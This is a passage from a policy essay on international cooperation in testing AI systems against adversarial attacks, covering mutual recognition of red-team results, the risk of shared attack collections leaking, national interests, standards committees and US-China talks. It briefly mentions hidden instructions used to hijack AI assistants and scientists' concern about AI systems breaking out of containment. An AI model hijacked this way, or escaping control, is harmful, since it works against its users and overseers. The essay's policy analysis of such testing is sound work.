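Under Article 39 of the AI Act, the EU can authorise assessment bodies from countries with which it has an agreement, if they meet the same requirements as European bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. But competent American and German laboratories could still disagree about what level of cybersecurity is "appropriate" for the tumour program.

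If countries recognize each other's test results, vendors might choose the country with the shortest test, so any agreement would need to set a minimum testing effort as well as a common method.

A more modest arrangement would be for each country to accept the other's test evidence but decide for itself whether a system passes. The French laboratory could share its threat model, attack logs and results, and the Japanese authorities could apply their own pass mark. They might accept more false alarms than the French authorities, for instance, if radiologists in Japanese hospitals reread every suspicious scan. This would save most of the cost of repeated testing without requiring the two countries to agree on how much risk to accept.

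### Should countries use the same tests?

The simplest argument for common standards is that they could reduce duplicated testing, since companies sell the same models in many countries. If ten countries each pay a team to attack the same model for a month, the teams may find much the same weaknesses. If the countries shared a test, the teams could use that time to look for other weaknesses, and smaller countries could benefit from work they could not afford alone.

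This argument works better for models than for complete systems. A firm in Nairobi and one in Lyon might build assistants on the same model but give them different permissions and use them in different languages. The joint test suggests that results in one language may not apply in another. A common test would need local additions and funding for them.

Using different tests also provides some safety. Suppose each country's team has a 30% chance of finding a particular serious weakness. If ten teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 97%. If all ten use the same procedure and it cannot detect the weakness, none will find it, however often they repeat the test. This is a good reason to standardise how teams report effort and success while leaving them free to invent their own attacks.

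A stronger argument for cooperation is that it would make test results easier to compare. Different tests can produce very different attack success rates for the same model, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Seah and colleagues warn that they cannot directly compare their pass rates with those from the Network's previous exercise, because the models, risks and languages differed. Agreement on even a few reporting rules would give buyers in every country more usable information.

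Countries may agree only on the least demanding text. A standards committee that works by consensus needs the support of most of its members, and it can get that support by choosing vague wording or leaving out the difficult part. The Network's omission of red-teaming looks like an example, though it may just as well reflect immature science. Countries can in principle add stricter national rules. But under World Trade Organization rules, they are expected to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A weak international standard could therefore make a strict national one harder to defend, although security and health count as legitimate aims.

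Supporters of common standards can also argue that knowledge of attacks is more useful when countries share it. In Gray Swan's public competition, attacks that worked on the most resistant model often worked on the others too. An institute that discovered such an attack could warn developers and governments elsewhere before criminals found it.

For the same reason, a leak could do a lot of harm. If ten institutes held a shared collection of attacks and each had a 3% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 26%. Developers could also train their models on a leaked collection, which would make it less useful as a test. The Canadian institute's proposal for selective disclosure reduces the risk, but it makes results harder for outsiders to check. Institutes could perhaps share the method and success rate with everyone, but share the attacks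 only with the affected developer and one other institute that would repeat the test.

### National interests

The Network's members do not all have the same aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US agency's AI centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for high-quality measurement. The agency also wants the work to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other governments surely pursue their own interests too, even if they say so less directly.

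Self-interest can favor common standards. American developers would save money if one evaluation satisfied ten governments, and Singapore and Kenya gain expertise by joining tests of foreign models. Cooperation becomes difficult when a government sees testing as a source of power over others.

In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that, as a result, Anthropic stopped UK officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration reversed its position the following month after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

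NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes Narayan as saying that countries relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If the UK, with the best-funded institute of its kind and a close relationship with Washington, could lose access to a model for several weeks, the Network's other members can hardly count on keeping theirs. Common test methods help a government only while it has access to models, so open models, or legal rights of access like those of the EU's AI Office, are important in a way that can be easy to overlook in technical discussions.

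China and India, two of the most populous countries, are not members of the Network, so its guidance does not represent them. China has also issued its own standard for generative AI with numerical pass marks, and a company that sells a chatbot in both China and Europe may have to prepare for two sets of tests. China and India both take part in the ISO and IEC committee, which makes it a better place to agree on terms across political divides. The smaller Network may still make faster progress on attacks because its members are more willing to share sensitive findings with one another.

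### Who sits on the committees

Countries vote on ISO and IEC standards through their national standards bodies, but individual experts write them. Employers usually pay for the experts' time, which favours large companies. These companies also employ many of the people who know most about adversarial attacks, so a committee without them would probably write a worse standard on the subject.

Companies that help write standards have an interest in requirements their own products can meet. A vendor of tumour-detection programs might reasonably argue that six months of adversarial training is too expensive, and a patient group might reply that a fooled program could lead to deaths. If only the vendor attends the meeting, the committee won't hear the patient group's argument. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half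 of the members it had identified on the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies.

European law requires the standards bodies to involve organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses. These organisations can comment on drafts, but they have few staff and many standards to follow. They have no vote when the national bodies approve a European standard.

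The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, has opened an inquiry into European AI standardisation. The Ombudsman can ask how the Commission supervises the process it started and can recommend changes, but the recommendations would not bind the Commission. The Ombudsman has no direct authority over CEN and CENELEC because they are private associations. The inquiry could make the process more open without changing who has the time and money to take part.

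The US government is trying to influence standards at an earlier stage. NIST is developing "zero drafts" of standards through a consortium that began with more than 280 organisations. It makes these drafts as complete as possible, then submits them to the private bodies that write the final versions. One draft covers how to test and evaluate AI systems. Zero drafts could save those bodies' committees months of work and bring in organisations that rarely attend their meetings. But whoever writes the first draft usually decides which questions the committee discusses, and most contributors to the zero drafts are likely to be American.

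### The US–China dialogue and the United Nations

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, but could not agree on what to call them. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both statements included a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would take place by November.

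The US-China talks touch on testing, but apparently not on standards. On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be valuable even if neither side changed its rules, but it would not oblige either country to use the other's methods or accept its results.

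Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that this did not appear in any written statement after the talks. An agreed test method would require much more, because it has to be written precisely enough for two laboratories to follow.

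The incident channel may be more useful for resilience. If someone used a hidden instruction to take over AI assistants in both countries, officials could use it to warn each other quickly. But they might not, because describing the attack would also tell a rival how to carry it out.

The United Nations' Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 researchers, published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI, where governments discuss how to respond to such evidence, was due to open in Geneva the following week. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency to which nearly every country belongs, writes technical standards, which the Panel and the Dialogue do not.

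In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes connecting the Network's institutes with the UN panel so that more of the world can help decide what to measure and how. Finlay heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI and co-led the session on safe and trustworthy AI in Geneva. The proposal would address the complaint that ten members are setting terms for everyone else. But it could slow the work, and the institutes would probably be reluctant to discuss new attacks in a forum open to 193 countries.

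*Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) describes an open letter from about 400 scientists, who asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Their main concern was AI systems that break out and attack others, but the register would still help people who test resilience if it included cases in which outsiders had hijacked a system. Testers could then compare their threat models with real attacks.

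The British government has made "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI the main theme of its G20 presidency. Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", so a binding global standard seems unlikely soon. A shared method for reporting attack tests would be easier to accept because each country could still set its own pass mark.
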